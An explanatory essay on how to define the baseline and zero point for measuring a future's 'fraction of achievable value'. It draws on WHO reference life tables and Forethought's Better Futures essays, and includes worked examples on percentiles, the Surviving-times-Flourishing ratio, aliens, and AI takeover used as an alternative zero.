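# Defining the best achievable future as a baseline for measuring how much value is lost

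## What a fraction of achievable value means

The fraction of achievable value measures how good a future is compared with the best future that could have come about. For example, a civilization might realize a tenth of the value it could have. The figure has no meaning without a baseline (the future that counts as 100%), a zero point (the outcome that counts as having no value) and a way to measure value in between. Frank Ramsey described a baseline in 1928 for the economics of saving, John Rawls described another for political philosophy, and in 2025 the research organisation Forethought proposed one for the long-term future of humanity. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because a future can come close to one baseline and reach only a tiny fraction of another.

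### A baseline in official statistics

Health statisticians already measure losses against a best achievable outcome. The World Health Organization (WHO) expresses the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to the loss of one year of full health. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) gives totals for countries and regions. Each total includes years of life lost to early death, which statisticians calculate by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the years a person of that age could still have expected to live. They take those expected years from a reference life table, which lists remaining life expectancy at each age based on a chosen set of death rates. This table is the baseline, and its makers have changed it several times.

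*WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2015* (Mathers, 2017) describes how the reference life table changed. The first Global Burden of Disease study, which covered 1990, used a model table, a standard pattern of mortality rather than one country's record. Its life expectancy at birth was 80 years for men and 82.5 years for women, the latter close to that of Japanese women, the highest then observed. For the 2010 study, researchers combined the lowest death rate observed in each age group in any country of more than 5 million people into one table for both sexes, with a life expectancy of 86 years. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which leads the study, used the same method for its later *Global Burden of Disease Study 2016 (GBD 2016) Reference Life Table*.

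WHO used the highest national life expectancy that demographers projected for 2050, about 92 years, because some of the experts it consulted objected that even the lowest observed death rates include deaths that prevention or treatment could have averted. Martinez, Soliz and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, accept that this may still be shorter than the longest lives humans could achieve, but defend it as a span that a substantial number of people alive today will probably reach.

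The effect on a single death at age 60 is large. Some agencies use simpler standards than a life table. *Years of life lost*, an article on causes of death in Germany, gives the results for two of them. One is a fixed reference age of 65 or 70, which Germany's federal health reporting offers, and the other is German life expectancy at birth.

| Standard | Life expectancy at birth | Years lost by a death at 60 |
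|---|---|---|
| Fixed age of 65 | not used | 5 |
| Fixed age of 70 | not used | 10 |
| German life expectancy at birth, 2017–2019 | 83.4 (women), 78.6 (men) | 23.4 (women), 18.6 (men) |
| Model table, 1990 study | 82.5 (women), 80.0 (men) | more than 22.5 (women), more than 20 (men) |
| Lowest observed death rates, 2010 study | 86.0 | more than 26 |
| Projected frontier for 2050, WHO | 91.94 | 32.65 |

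The "more than" entries come from subtraction. Deaths before 60 lower the average life expectancy at birth, so a person who has reached 60 can expect to live beyond that average. The last figure comes from the year-by-year version of WHO's table in DCP3's *Annex 4B. Methods and Summary Results*, part of a reference work on priorities in disease control.

The death is the same in every row. If each year lived counts equally, a life of 60 years is 92% of a full life by the first standard and 65% by the last. The standard also affects which deaths count as losses. Martinez and colleagues count 3.9 million deaths from four major groups of chronic disease in the Americas in 2015, about 62% of them at age 70 or later. With a fixed reference age of 70, the deaths at 70 or later add nothing to the total loss. With WHO's table, they account for 37% of the 85 million years lost.

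The result depends on how each year is valued as well as on the length of the life table. The first Global Burden of Disease study discounted future years by 3% annually and gave less weight to years lived at young and old ages. With both adjustments, Mathers reports, a death in infancy came to 33 DALYs. WHO has since dropped the adjustments, and on its 2050 table the same death counts as almost 92 lost years. Most of that increase comes from valuing years differently, which changes the measure of value rather than the baseline.

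### Sizes of value, and gambles

A ranking of futures from worst to best gives their ordinal value. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the ranking does not show whether B is almost as good as A or barely better than C. Cardinal value also includes how much better one future is than another. A fraction of achievable value requires cardinal value, and it is not obvious how the sizes of these differences should be determined.

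Value need not be proportional to a count of something, such as years or happy people. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, point out that the conventional quality-adjusted life year assumes risk neutrality about length of life, which means a person should be indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none. Many people would take the certain year. If we measure value by choices between gambles, the second year is worth less to them than the first.

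Health economists use a method called the standard gamble to infer values from such choices. An interviewer asks a respondent to compare the certainty of living in some state of ill health with a treatment that would bring full health with probability *p* and death otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until the respondent finds the two equally good. If this happens at 80%, the state has a value of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Some respondents consider certain states worse than death, and those states receive negative values.

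Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) applies the same idea to the future of civilization, with extinction in place of death. It defines an excellent future as more than twice as good as a lesser one if a 50–50 gamble between the excellent future and near-term extinction is better than getting the lesser future for certain. The comparison depends on which prospect (a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability) is better according to a moral view, not on which one people would choose in an interview.

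For gambles to yield consistent numbers, the moral view must meet four conditions, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made the foundation of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
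- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A with extinction otherwise is better than a 30% chance of B with extinction otherwise, and the same holds for any other probability above zero and any other shared alternative.

If a view meets all four, some value function *v* assigns a number to every outcome so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. A prospect's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

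Some moral views do not meet these conditions. Forethought's example is a view on which certain pairs of prospects cannot be compared, which violates completeness. The view that no improvement could justify even the smallest added chance of extinction violates continuity. On that view, no gamble that risks extinction is exactly as good as a safe, middling future, so that future has no fraction. The conditions do not, however, presuppose consequentialism, the doctrine that one should always bring about the best outcome. A person can rank all prospects in this way and still believe that some ways of bringing about the best one are wrong.

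The gamble definition also makes a low fraction a stronger claim than it sounds. If a future is "a tenth" as good as the best, with extinction as zero, then an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Forethought accepts that such implications are hard to believe of futures that seem wonderful. One can respond by raising the fraction or by doubting that gambles measure goodness. Two people may agree about every life in a future but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and on this definition the more cautious of them will give a middling future a higher value. A critic may say that they disagree about risk and not about how good the future is. The definition does not separate the two, but this is what allows it to give each number a precise meaning.

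### Choosing a zero and a unit

The four conditions do not determine a unique value function. If *v* represents a moral view, so does any function *w* = *a* × *v* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any number. Changing *a* changes the size of the unit, and changing *b* moves the zero, but neither affects any comparison between prospects.

The zero point and unit of a temperature scale are also arbitrary. A Fahrenheit temperature is the Celsius temperature multiplied by 1.8, plus 32, so three days at 10, 20 and 40 °C are at 50, 68 and 104 °F. The hottest day's temperature is twice the middle day's in Celsius but about one and a half times in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The middle day is one third of the way from the coolest to the hottest, which is 10 degrees out of 30 in Celsius and 18 out of 54 in Fahrenheit.

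The fraction of achievable value is such a ratio:

fraction = (*v*(future) − *v*(zero point)) ÷ (*v*(baseline) − *v*(zero point))

The value shortfall is the difference that remains, *v*(baseline) − *v*(future).

Suppose that on some scale extinction has a value of 20, the actual future 50 and the best achievable future 100. With extinction as the zero point, the fraction of achievable value is (50 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.375. The actual future is therefore as good as a gamble with a 37.5% chance of the best future and a 62.5% chance of extinction, because the gamble's expected value is 0.375 × 100 + 0.625 × 20 = 50. Doubling every value and adding 10 changes the three values to 50, 110 and 210, but the fraction is still (110 − 50) ÷ (210 − 50) = 0.375.

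With the worst outcome as the zero point, the same future scores (50 + 100) ÷ (100 + 100), or 0.75, meaning it is as good as a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst. Both figures are correct, and the shortfall is 50 units in both cases, but the first makes the civilization seem to have wasted most of its chances, while the second makes it seem to have done rather well. Extinction scores 0.6 on the second scale. Any future worse than the zero point gets a negative fraction, so the worst outcome scores −1.5 on the first scale. Forethought sets the zero point at extinction, which is disputed.

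The arithmetic works within one moral view at a time. Two people with different moral theories have separate value functions, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit, and the four conditions don't give these functions a common unit.

### Three readings of "achievable"

The formula needs a baseline, and the word "achievable" does not pick one out. It can refer to whatever the laws of physics allow with the matter and energy within reach. On this reading the scale is enormous. Forethought puts the number of galaxies that a civilization from Earth could still affect at 20 billion. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. (Forethought's own baseline is a matter of probability, the 99.99th percentile of a distribution over futures, although it too can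 involve this cosmic scale.)

A government would more naturally take "achievable" to mean what realistic institutions could reach, given how people behave and what states can enforce. Reference tables of the lowest observed death rates are close to this reading, since some country has achieved each rate with existing institutions. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses a narrower standard. It describes the international table as an aspirational level that all countries might be able to achieve, but uses the Dutch national life table because its figures are for Dutch health policy and the national table may better show what policy could gain. A local standard hides differences between places, because an early death counts as a smaller loss where life expectancy is low. Martinez and colleagues consider it an advantage of a common table that a death at a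 given age counts as the same loss everywhere. WHO's 2050 frontier fits this reading less well, since it is a projection of what some country will reach and not a record of what any has reached.

The baseline can also be a moral ideal, a world in which people and institutions do everything that justice or morality requires, whether or not anyone expects them to. In health, this might be a world where nobody dies for lack of an existing treatment. Such a world is physically possible, but perhaps no realistic reform would bring it about.

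The fraction of value a future achieves depends on which maximum it is measured against. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and some future has a value of 30. If the best that realistic institutions could reach is 40, that future achieves 75% of the maximum. It achieves 25% if the maximum is a moral ideal worth 120, and 1% if it is a physical limit of 3,000. A reader who is told only that the future achieves "1% of what it could have" cannot know whether its institutions failed badly or came close to the best that institutions can do.

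### The total view, and ceilings on value

The size of the physical maximum depends on what makes a future valuable, and above all on whether more people make it better. Views differ on this in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 8 each come to 80 billion, and 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 2 each come to 200 billion, so the larger population is better and the smaller one has 0.4 of its value, if an empty world counts as zero. A critical-level view can reverse this ranking, because each person adds their wellbeing minus a set critical level, so anyone below that level reduces the total. With a critical level of 3, the smaller population is worth 50 billion and the larger one −100 billion. The two views therefore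 put different futures at the top of the scale used to calculate the fraction.

The total view is normally unbounded, which means that there is no limit to how much value a possible world could contain. An unbounded view can still have a best achievable future, because a civilization with finite resources can create only a limited amount of value. On a bounded view, no possible world can exceed a fixed amount of value, and further improvements add less and less value as a world approaches that limit.

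On the total view, every star contributes equally, so a future with one star's worth of flourishing achieves 10⁻²² of the value of a civilization that fills the 10²² stars Forethought takes to be within reach. On a bounded view, the value of *n* stars might instead be *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), with a ceiling of 1. One star then has a value of 0.5 and 10²² stars have a value just below 1, so the fraction is about one half. Forethought reports that the implications of views on which value is proportional to resources can seem fanatical. On such views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed happy and free society of a hundred billion people confined to the solar system. This is one reason people give for believing in a ceiling.

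A ceiling on value keeps the one-star future's fraction near one half only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to come near it. Forethought observes that the universe may contain a vast number of other civilizations, and that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would then apply to their value and ours together. Suppose they already fill 10³⁰ stars. Anything humanity adds is then a very short step along a curve that has almost flattened out. Over so short a step the curve is practically a straight line, so the value humanity adds is nearly proportional to the number of stars it settles, and the one-star future's fraction is again about 10⁻²².

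## The 99.99th-percentile future as the top of the scale

Forethought sets 100% on its scale at a future that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. If all the ways the future could go are ranked from worst to best on some moral view and weighted by probability, the best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile. Humanity therefore has about one chance in 10,000 of a future at least as good. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) collects six essays that rely on this baseline. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote two of them with Fin Moorhouse, including *No Easy Eutopia*, and one with Philip Trammell.

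A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Under the gamble definition, a mostly-great future is at least as good as a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. Value does not jump at either threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rise from 10% to 20% adds as much value as a rise from 45% to 55%, although only the second makes a future mostly great.

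Futures above the 99.99th percentile can score more than 100%, as a footnote in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement to the series, confirms. A future twice as good as the one at the cut-off scores 200%. *No Easy Eutopia* defines a best feasible future less precisely, as *any* future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile, and gives such futures a value of 1. This cannot be exactly right if some of them are better than others.

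The percentile is based on how probable futures are, not on how many are possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, illustrates the difference between possible and likely uses of resources with the example of a car. Almost all ways of arranging matter fail to produce a working car, but this doesn't mean General Motors will probably fail to produce one. When the paper discusses the best outcomes on different moral theories, however, it sets probability aside and counts as possible whatever physics and accessible resources allow. A possible future with a one-in-a-trillion chance can set the top of that scale, but it has almost no effect on the 99.99th percentile.

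### Percentile or maximum

MacAskill has also described the baseline without the percentile. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called a future near-best if it is at least 90% as good as "a future that we could have". Aaron Bergman (aaronb50 on the Effective Altruism Forum) interpreted the measure as a percentage of the value of the best possible future, and doubted that it was a good measure.

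Suppose that people in a hundred years conclude that their world is 50% as good as the best alternative. They then realize that there had once been a 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of an outcome five times as good as that alternative, so their score falls to 10%. If the old maximum was worth 100, their world is still worth 50, and the newly discovered outcome, worth 500, would have added 500 × 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ to the expected value of the future, a negligible amount.

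As the outcome becomes even less likely, its contribution to expected value shrinks further towards zero, but the score stays at 10% as long as the probability is above zero. The score returns to 50% only when the probability is exactly zero. Bergman does not call this a technical error, but he worries that 10% and 50% sound like very different worlds, and that a reader cannot tell whether a fivefold gap reflects a real difference in value or a remote possibility that nobody could have brought about.

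If the question is what physics would have allowed, the outcome counts however unlikely it was, and 10% is the right answer. But the maximum is a poor baseline for judging how well a civilization used its chances, because the score can depend on an outcome that was never a serious prospect.

A commenter replying to Bergman suggested replacing the maximum with the 99.9th percentile of outcomes, as judged beforehand. Forethought's written definition already had this form, with a higher cut-off. The commenter admitted that the right cut-off is not obvious, but guessed that people who estimate such percentages already leave out the most remote outcomes because the maximum is hard to reason about. The commenter also mentioned the alternative of using the average value of the upper tail, such as the best 0.1% of futures.

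Both repairs deal with Bergman's case. A percentile does not depend on how good the futures above the cut-off are, whereas the tail average counts their value in proportion to their probability. Suppose that every future in the top 0.1% is worth 1, and that we then discover a one-in-a-billion chance of a future worth a million. The 99.9th percentile is still 1, but the tail average rises by about 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000 ÷ 0.001 = 1, so a baseline set by the tail average doubles and every score halves. Expected value also rises, by 0.001. Remote outcomes can therefore change the tail average a great deal, but only if they are good enough to affect expected value, which they may be on views that set no upper limit on value.

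Bergman's objection also applies to a maximum used in *Beyond Existential Risk*. The paper examines whether the best uses of resources produce more than a thousand times as much value, per unit of resources, as the rest. The best uses are those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in the distribution. The rest are the uses with positive value that fall below 90% of the efficiency at the 99.9th percentile. Suppose the best uses are 300 times as good as the rest, and someone then discovers an astronomically unlikely use that is five times as efficient as any other. The ratio rises to 1,500, and the thesis changes from false to true. Using a percentile to define both groups would prevent this.

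### The cut-off on a toy distribution

The choice between the 99.9th percentile, the 99.99th and the maximum can make a large difference, and we can calculate how large with a model from Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia*. The model treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A single factor near 0 is enough to ruin a future. In one of the essay's examples, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is 0.03.

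With five factors, the expected value of the future is (½)⁵, or about 0.031. The essay gives 0.034 for the 75th percentile and about 0.48 for the best feasible future. It calls the latter the 99.9th percentile, but its definition of the best feasible future requires the 99.99th.

The correct figure is higher. The chance that the product of five such factors exceeds some value *x* is

1 − *x* (1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *x*

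Setting this chance to 0.001 gives *x* ≈ 0.477, which matches the essay, and setting it to 0.0001 gives *x* ≈ 0.641. A future at the 99.99th percentile could have all five factors at about 0.91. The product can approach its upper limit of 1 but never reach it.

| Baseline | Its value | Score of a future with the mean value | Chance of a mostly-great future | Chance of a near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
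| 99.9th percentile | 0.477 | 6.5% | 1.6% | 0.18% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.641 | 4.9% | 0.62% | 0.027% |
| Upper limit | 1 | 3.1% | 0.075% | 0.00001% |

A future with the mean value scores badly in every row, and its score falls by only about half from the first row to the last. The chance of a near-best future is far more sensitive to the baseline, falling from about 1 in 560 with the 99.9th percentile to about 1 in 10 million with the upper limit. Using the average value of the best futures as the baseline gives scores between those for the percentiles and the limit. The best 0.1% of futures average 0.55, so the mean scores 5.7% against that baseline, and the best 0.01% average 0.69, which lowers the score to 4.5%.

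The choice between the two percentiles can change whether a moral view counts as "fussy", Forethought's term for a view on which mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, below 1%) if humanity survives but people make no more serious effort than today to bring about the very best outcomes. If the toy distribution described that situation, the chance of a mostly-great future would be 0.62% with the 99.99th percentile as the baseline, which would make the view fussy, but 1.6% with the 99.9th, which would not.

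The gap between the 99.99th percentile and the maximum widens as more factors are added. With ten factors, the mean value is 1/1,024 and the 99.99th percentile is about 0.11, so a future with the mean value scores 0.88% against the percentile and 0.098% against the maximum, a ninefold difference. Nobody has measured these factors or shown that they are independent, so these figures are not estimates of the real future. They do show how much a score of a "tenth" or a "hundredth" may depend on the choice of cut-off.

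### When the odds change

A percentile is insensitive to astronomically small probabilities, but very sensitive to probabilities close to its cut-off. Suppose the best future has a value of 100 and a probability of 0.02%, and the next best has a value of 10. The top 0.01% of the distribution then consists entirely of the future worth 100, so that future is the baseline, and a future worth 10 scores 10%.

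Now suppose that the probability of the best future falls to 0.005%, and the future worth 10 becomes more likely by the same amount. The best future now makes up only half of the top 0.01% of the distribution, so the 99.99th percentile drops to 10. The future worth 10 therefore scores 100% instead of 10%, and the best future scores 1,000%, even though the expected value of humanity's future has fallen by 0.0135 units.

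The maximum stays at 100 throughout, so it avoids this jump. The average value of the top 0.01% of futures falls less abruptly than the percentile, from 100 to 55, so a future worth 10 rises from 10% to 18% of that average.

Whether the baseline should fall depends on why the probability fell. If engineers discovered an obstacle and concluded that the best future had never been as likely as they thought, then the baseline was always 10 and the earlier score was a mistake. But if a government's decision made the best future less likely, lowering the baseline to 10 would mean that the damage no longer counts as lost value.

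The essays describe the distribution in three ways, which treat these cases differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse refer to "our distribution of how well things could go" in the introduction to *No Easy Eutopia* and to "a well-informed probability distribution over all futures" in its technical part. MacAskill and Trammell refer to "your probability distribution over value" in the supplement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in a footnote why they do not use the reader's own distribution. If the baseline were a point on the distribution a reader holds at the time of reading, that reader could never discover, while holding the same moral view, that the best feasible future is better or worse than they had thought. They also want the term to refer permanently to one future. Otherwise an intervention that improved every outcome would also raise the standard, and the best feasible future would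 move further away as people approached it.

The toy distribution gives a small example of this retreat. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of extinction, and the five-factor model describes the futures in which it survives. The top 0.01% of all futures is then the top 0.0125% of the surviving ones, which puts the baseline at 0.627. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise the baseline to 0.641, so if people then recalculated the scores, each surviving future's score would fall by about 2% of its previous value.

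MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore use the probabilities of an observer who knows far more than we do but still cannot predict chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. They call this probability distribution "pseudo-objective". The observer must remain partly ignorant because someone who knew everything would assign the actual future a probability of 100%. That future would then occupy every percentile, so whatever humanity ended up with would count as the best feasible future. Like the value function, this distribution is specific to one moral view and does not average over several.

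This is the best of the three definitions, but nobody knows the distribution it relies on. An estimate that a future has "10% of the value of a best feasible future" therefore includes a guess about what a better-informed observer would consider a one-in-10,000 success. As in the example above, much can depend on whether that observer would give the best future a probability of 0.02% or 0.005%.

Although the supplement refers to "your" distribution, MacAskill and Trammell also keep the baseline fixed when the reader learns something new. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If humanity survives, the future has an expected value of 19% of the baseline in the well-run world and 1% in the badly run one, for an average of 10%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in the first and 38% in the second. Someone who learns that they have just averted a catastrophe should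 therefore be 95% confident that the world is badly run, and should expect a surviving future to be worth only 1.9% of the same baseline.

A moving baseline could hide that bad news. If the original baseline is 100 units, the expected value of a surviving future falls from 10 units to 1.9. If a new calculation then put the best feasible future at only 10 units, the score would rise from 10% to 19%, even though the expected value had fallen by about four fifths. MacAskill and Trammell warn of this kind of confusion in a footnote, and avoid it by using the future that the reader thought was the best feasible one before the news.

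### Surviving and flourishing

The fraction of achievable value does most of its work in an argument about priorities. MacAskill and Trammell want to compare efforts to prevent catastrophe with efforts to improve the futures in which humanity survives. They write the expected value of the long-term future as a product of two numbers:

expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

*S*, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it avoids such a loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Futures after a near-total loss count as worth about zero. The product of *S* and *F* leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries, on the assumption that no present action can change it.

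As an illustration, they set *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, so expected value is 8% of the baseline. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise *S* to 1 and add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the baseline. Raising every surviving future to the baseline, on average, would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. On these numbers, non-flourishing is a problem 36 times as large as non-survival. In general the ratio is

*S*(1 − *F*) ÷ *F*(1 − *S*)

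The ratio is the same if one compares a 1% reduction in each problem, as MacAskill and Trammell prefer. Comparing one percentage point of *S* with one percentage point of *F* instead gives *S* ÷ *F*, or 8. The larger ratio varies with the inputs, and is 1.9 when *S* is 0.65 and *F* is 0.5, but 9,801 when *S* is 0.99 and *F* is 0.01. MacAskill and Trammell settle on a figure on the order of 100.

The ratio also varies with the baseline. If a better-informed observer would put the 99.99th percentile twice as high and nothing else changed, *F* would be 0.05 and the ratio would be 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 76, even though every future would have the same value as before. On the five-factor toy distribution, with *S* again at 0.8, the ratio is 57 with the 99.9th percentile as the baseline, 78 with the 99.99th and 124 with the upper limit.

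None of this changes what any given act would achieve. The table below shows the gains in fixed units, with the original baseline set at 100.

| | Baseline of 100 | Baseline of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gain from eliminating the risk of catastrophe | 2 units | 2 units |
| Gain from raising surviving futures to the baseline | 72 units | 152 units |
| Ratio of the two problems | 36 | 76 |
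| Gain from an act that raises *S* by one percentage point | 0.1 units | 0.1 units |
| Gain from an act that makes surviving futures 1 unit better on average | 0.8 units | 0.8 units |

The ratio grew because "solving" non-flourishing now means reaching a more distant goal. Someone with a fixed budget has no reason to choose differently between the two acts in the last rows, since the second is eight times as valuable on either baseline. One of MacAskill's own comparisons also holds on either baseline. He notes that raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. In fixed units, that improvement from 10 to 12.5 has the same value whether the baseline is 100 or 200.

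Combining the larger ratio with an old estimate of how easy the problem is to solve makes the case for working on it look stronger than it is. An act that makes surviving futures 1 unit better closes 1.11% of the gap to a baseline of 100, but only 0.53% of the gap to a baseline of 200. Closing each 1% of the gap is worth 0.72 units in the first case and 1.52 in the second, so the act is worth 0.8 units either way. MacAskill and Trammell estimate that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, and more neglected by about the same factor. Anyone who increases the scale of the problem by adopting a higher baseline must also lower their estimate of its tractability.

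Changing the baseline can also change *S*. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near-zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero on the scale, and humanity fails to "survive", in their sense, if something all but guarantees such a future. Raising the baseline from 100 to 200 widens the near-zero range from 0.1 to 0.2 units on either side of extinction, so being locked into a future worth 0.15 units changes from survival to catastrophe. The ratio of 76 assumes that no future moves into the near-zero range in this way.

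Some of the futures in that range could be wonderful. On the total view, they include a happy and free society that never leaves the solar system, so anything that permanently confined humanity there would count as a failure to survive. A contributor to the forum's *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns against picturing such near-zero futures as empty, because their joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good in the world so far.

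## Human extinction as the zero of the scale

Forethought sets the value of human extinction at 0, and defines extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor taking its place. A future about as good as extinction therefore scores close to zero. A future in which humans die out but conscious AI systems go on to live good lives does not count as extinction under this definition, and could score highly.

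The definition does not specify when or how humanity dies out. Humanity could die out in agony next year, or painlessly after a billion happy years, and these outcomes do not have the same value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) uses a more exact reference point, taking the value of humanity's future to be whatever the world would lose if humanity died out immediately and painlessly.

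Greaves also suggests that one species or kind of machine could replace another without catastrophe if the newcomers were intelligent and sentient. Even AI systems that feel nothing could be acceptable successors if they created many other beings with good lives.

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell set the zero at the extinction of all life that originated on Earth. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other species would not count as zero. The Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and they think it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilization in that time. If the chance were 60%, and the new civilization did as well on average as ours would have, the pandemic would destroy only 40% of the future's expected value.

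### Counting only the difference humanity makes

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The universe may contain other civilizations, whose achievements would dominate any score based on total value. Suppose they produce 1,000,000 units of value whatever we do, and humanity could add at most 100. If humanity adds 10, the total reaches 99.991% of its maximum, and if humanity goes extinct, it reaches 99.990%. Measured by the difference humanity makes, these outcomes score 10% and 0%. Greaves excludes distant aliens for a similar reason. Their survival would not make our extinction less of a catastrophe, because what matters is the amount of value lost, not its share of the universe's total.

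If value simply adds up, this choice makes no substantive difference, because the million units appear in every outcome and cancel out when we subtract the value of extinction. The choice matters on views that put a ceiling on value, because small futures can avoid scoring near zero only if the ceiling applies to humanity's own contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a ceiling has a serious drawback, since it can favour one act even when another gives the universe better prospects.

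For example, suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. One act changes nothing. A second act adds 11 if the rest is worth 0, and destroys 10 if the rest is worth 10. The universe ends up worth 0 or 10 after the first act and 0 or 11 after the second, again with equal probability, so the second seems clearly better. But on a view that counts any gain humanity makes as at most 5 and counts losses in full, the second act is worth (5 − 10) ÷ 2 = −2.5, which is worse than changing nothing.

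### When aliens would fill the gap

Other civilizations can also affect the score directly, by using resources that humanity would otherwise have used. MacAskill and Trammell think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did.

Let *f* be the expected value of humanity's future before we take aliens into account, and *f\** the value of the best feasible future. In our absence, aliens would use a share *A* of the resources that we would have used. MacAskill and Trammell make three simplifying assumptions:

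- If humanity and the aliens meet, they split evenly the resources that both would have used.
- On average, both put resources to equally valuable uses.
- Value is proportional to resources.

Without us, the aliens would have produced *fA* from the contested resources. Our presence costs them half of this, *fA*/2, whether we go on to do well or badly. MacAskill and Trammell therefore subtract that amount from both the expected future and the best one:

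fraction = (*f* − *fA*/2) ÷ (*f\** − *fA*/2)

With *f* = 0.1, *f\** = 1 and *A* = 0.5, the fraction is 0.075 ÷ 0.975, or about 7.7%, compared with 10% if there are no aliens. The fraction is lower with aliens because subtracting 0.025 from both values removes a quarter of the expected future's value but only a fortieth of the best future's.

The formula leaves out the resources that humanity loses to the aliens. If the split is even, humanity loses *A*/2 of what it would have had. The expected future then makes a difference of *f*(1 − *A*/2) − *fA*/2, which simplifies to *f*(1 − *A*). The best future makes a difference of *f\**(1 − *A*/2) − *fA*/2. With the same numbers, the fraction is 0.05 ÷ 0.725, or 6.9%.

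The omission matters more as *A* rises. If aliens would have used everything, and used it as well as we do on average, humanity's expected contribution should be zero. The fuller formula gives 0% in that case, while the published one gives 5.3%.

### AI takeover as an alternative zero

Aliens create a further problem for MacAskill and Trammell. Suppose AI systems that feel nothing take over the Earth and fill space with something worthless, such as paperclips. If the cosmos is otherwise empty, this is about as bad as extinction. If the AI systems displace aliens who would have made good use of the space, it is worse than extinction, with a value of −0.025 in the example above.

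This causes a problem for the division between Surviving and Flourishing. The takeover scores −2.6%, well outside the near-zero range of 0.1 percentage points, so it would count as a very bad form of survival, and work to prevent it would count as work on Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell want to show that Flourishing deserves more attention, but not by counting the prevention of AI takeover as part of it. When they compare the two kinds of work, they therefore set the zero at the takeover and measure how much better a future is than that.

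| Outcome, with *A* = 0.5 | Difference made | Score with extinction as zero | Score with AI takeover as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI that feels nothing and spreads | −0.025 | −2.6% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Expected future if humanity survives | 0.075 | 7.7% | 10% |
| Best feasible future | 0.975 | 100% | 100% |

MacAskill and Trammell write that aliens still reduce *F* with the new zero, but on their own assumptions the reduction disappears. If the AI systems would displace the same aliens that humanity would, the displaced value cancels out and the score returns to *f* ÷ *f\**, or 10%. The fuller formula also gives 10%.

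The new zero also causes the same problem for extinction, which now scores 2.5% because aliens would create some value in the space we left empty. That score is outside the near-zero range, so the definition, taken literally, would count human extinction as a form of survival.

### Other possible zeros

A zero point need not be neutral in itself. Greaves observes that the value of humanity's future is already a difference between two values, so we can talk about a fraction of it without assuming that the scale has a privileged zero.

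With extinction as the zero of the scale, we can say that a future achieves a tenth of the difference between extinction and the best future without deciding whether a world without people is good, bad or neutral. This still leaves open why extinction should be the zero, and whether the best future is better than extinction.

The table shows how much the choice of zero matters for a future worth 10 units more than extinction, when the best feasible future is worth 100 units more than extinction. The other assumed values are −100 for the worst feasible future, 1 for a continuation of the present world, and 1,000,000 for what other civilizations produce.

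| Zero point | Score of the future | Score of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0% |
| Worst feasible future | 55% | 50% |
| Present world, continued | 9.1% | −1.0% |
| Empty universe | 99.991% | 99.990% |
| Population at Broome's neutral level | 10% | 0% |

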